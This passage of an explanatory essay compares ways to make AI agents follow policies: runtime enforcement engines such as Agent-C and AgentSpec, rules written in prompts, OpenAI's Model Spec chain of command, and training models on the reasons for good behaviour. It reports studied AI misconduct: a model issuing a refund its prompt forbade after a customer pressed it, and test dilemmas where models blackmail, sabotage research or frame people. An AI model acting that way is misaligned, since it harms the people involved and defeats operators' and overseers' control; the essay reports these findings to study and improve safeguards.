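Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. They measured conformance, which is how well the agent follows the policies on tool use, and utility, which is how many tasks it completes while following them.

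| Model | Enforcement | Conformance | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 77.4% | 71.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | None | 83.7% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 70.6% |

For open-weight models, average conformance was 38 percent without enforcement, 74 percent with DynaGuard, 82 percent with AgentSpec and 100 percent with Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues, who developed Agent-C, ran this comparison, so AgentSpec's score may partly depend on how well they expressed the policies in its language.

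The design should produce perfect conformance, provided the formal rules match the policy and the functions that read the shop's records are correct. The rise in utility is more informative, because strict rules could easily have stopped the agent from finishing its work. But a task completed by breaking a rule doesn't count toward utility, so some of the gain may come from violations that Agent-C turned into compliant completions.

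### When the rules conflict

AgentSpec's definition applies the enforcement of each activated rule in turn, with no priorities and no check for conflicts. Suppose a transfer activates two rules, one that stops the agent and one that replaces the transfer with a message to the bank. Read literally, the definition has the agent stop if the stopping rule comes last, but send the message and carry on if the replacement rule comes last. Katz had proposed scenarios partly to avoid override code whose effect depends on such details, and a block by one b-thread holds regardless of the order in which the b-threads are written.

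Agent-C also avoids this dependence on order, because it joins all the rules into one formula. Any rule can block a call, much as any b-thread can block an event. If the model finds no compliant call within a set number of attempts, Agent-C records an error with possible reasons, which the model receives in its next prompt. A language model can also reply in words when it has no permitted call, so it is less likely to get stuck on conflicting rules than DeepRM, the scheduler that can only start a job or pass. However, replying doesn't complete the blocked task, so a customer who asked for a refund still wouldn't receive it.

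The systems differ more in how they handle duties. If the model tries to finish with a file still open, Agent-C ends the session with an error but doesn't close the file. It has no equivalent of a request, because every call has to come from the model. AgentSpec can carry out an action itself, but its definition has no step where another rule could veto that action first. In a behavioral program, one b-thread could request closing the file and others could still block it. With the must-finish mark, a suitable arbiter would also avoid earlier choices that made closing impossible, at least if neither the customer nor another program interfered.

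### Rules that stand only in the prompt

The simplest alternative is to write the rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The model can interpret words such as "diagnosis" or "consent", so nobody has to define events. But nothing forces it to follow the rules. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, a simulated customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund, although its prompt prohibited this. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

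A long list of rules is harder to follow even when nobody argues. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports how often GPT-4o followed various instructions given one at a time. It included required keywords 98 percent of the time, avoided forbidden ones 95 percent of the time, used bullet points as instructed 88 percent of the time and wrote the right number of sentences 73 percent of the time. If success on each were independent, the chance of following all four would be

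0.98 × 0.95 × 0.88 × 0.73 ≈ 0.60

On the same assumption, a model that followed each of 50 rules 99 percent of the time would follow all of them together only 61 percent of the time.

A model's chance of following one rule may depend on how many others it has, since extra instructions can also make each one harder to follow. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, who gave 20 models between 10 and 500 rules, each requiring a keyword in the answer. The strongest models performed steadily up to a certain number of rules and then declined more sharply. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes overloaded models skipping requirements, mixing up which instruction applies to what, or continuing with plausible text that no longer answers the task. Its measurements come from GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, so they don't show how many rules current models can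 handle.

An engine checks its fiftieth rule as reliably as its first. Keyword rules would suit an engine perfectly, but the rules people most want to leave in a prompt are usually harder to check.

Prompts can also contain contradictory instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, handles these with a chain of command that ranks instructions by source. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested models on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the document. In one prompt, a developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user then asks for three. The right answer is one haiku, because the developer outranks the user.

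Overall compliance was 72 percent for GPT-4o, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures combine results on conflicts with results on every other kind of guidance, and GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers, including its own. Guo and Wolfe report that newer models respect the chain of command better, but even the best one failed on about one in nine prompts, which were everyday requests without tricks.

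### Teaching reasons instead of cases

Many developers would respond to these failures by improving the model's judgment instead of adding rules. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI also retired most of the detailed style guidance. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that models should now adapt their style to what people prefer.

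Some rules become unnecessary as models improve. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published seven months before the revision, gives the example of telling models to show their working before answering a hard calculation. Later models learned to do this in training.

The best evidence for teaching models the reasons for good behavior comes from Anthropic's experiments on its own older models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested models on fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar cases in which the assistant behaved well reduced misconduct on the test only from 22 to 15 percent. When the example responses also discussed the ethics of the choice, misconduct fell to about 3 percent.

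Training on cases like the test did not improve the model's results on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues therefore tried training on conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This improved the test results just as much with about 1/28 of the training text, and the model also did better on a broader audit. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. The misconduct rate was 19 percent without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should behave).

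In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different specifications, then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models adopted different values.

A scenario has the same weakness as training on cases, because it covers only what its author thought of. For example, an agent that blackmails an engineer by email makes an ordinary tool call, and only the message's content is wrong. No rule about the order of calls would catch it, and a classifier might miss a veiled threat. A model that understands why blackmail is wrong may also behave well in situations that nobody listed.

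With more training on similar cases, Kutasov and colleagues reduced misconduct on the dilemmas to about 1 percent. This does not guarantee the same rate outside the tests. The dilemmas are unusually tempting by design, so the figure may overstate the risk in ordinary work, or understate it in situations unlike any in the tests. If the forbidden action is an exact tool call, an engine can rule it out whatever the model has learned.

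### Firm boundaries are still rules

OpenAI's revised Model Spec still relies partly on rules. Most of its guidance consists of defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits where people need protection, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the red lines unchanged and the chain of command essentially the same. He regards the five values as rules of action, in contrast to the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution. The revision did loosen one rule, on controlling side effects, by moving it from the root level, where users cannot override it, to the user level, where they can.

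OpenAI's earlier post explains why more intelligent models would not make written rules obsolete. Intelligence alone does not determine how to weigh values against each other, and people need a text they can debate, test against and revise. Advocates of scenarios similarly argue for keeping each requirement separate, so that someone who disagrees with a rule can find it and change it.

The chain of command also resembles the priorities that Berzack and Katz gave to blocks in their Connect4 program. If a user asks for a humorous insult, the request outranks the default policy against abuse, just as a strong request overrides a soft block. No request can override the rule against helping someone make a bomb, just as none can override a hard block. But in the chain of command, the model has to apply the ranking itself and sometimes gets it wrong.

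An engine could not simply take over these boundaries. Help with a bomb usually consists of text, so the engine would again depend on a classifier to recognise it. The shop's refund policy is easier to enforce, because the forbidden action is a tool call and the shop's records show which account the customer paid from. The shop could put that policy in both the prompt and the engine. The model could then take the rule into account when planning and explain it to the customer, and the engine would block a forbidden refund even if the customer persuaded the model to issue it.
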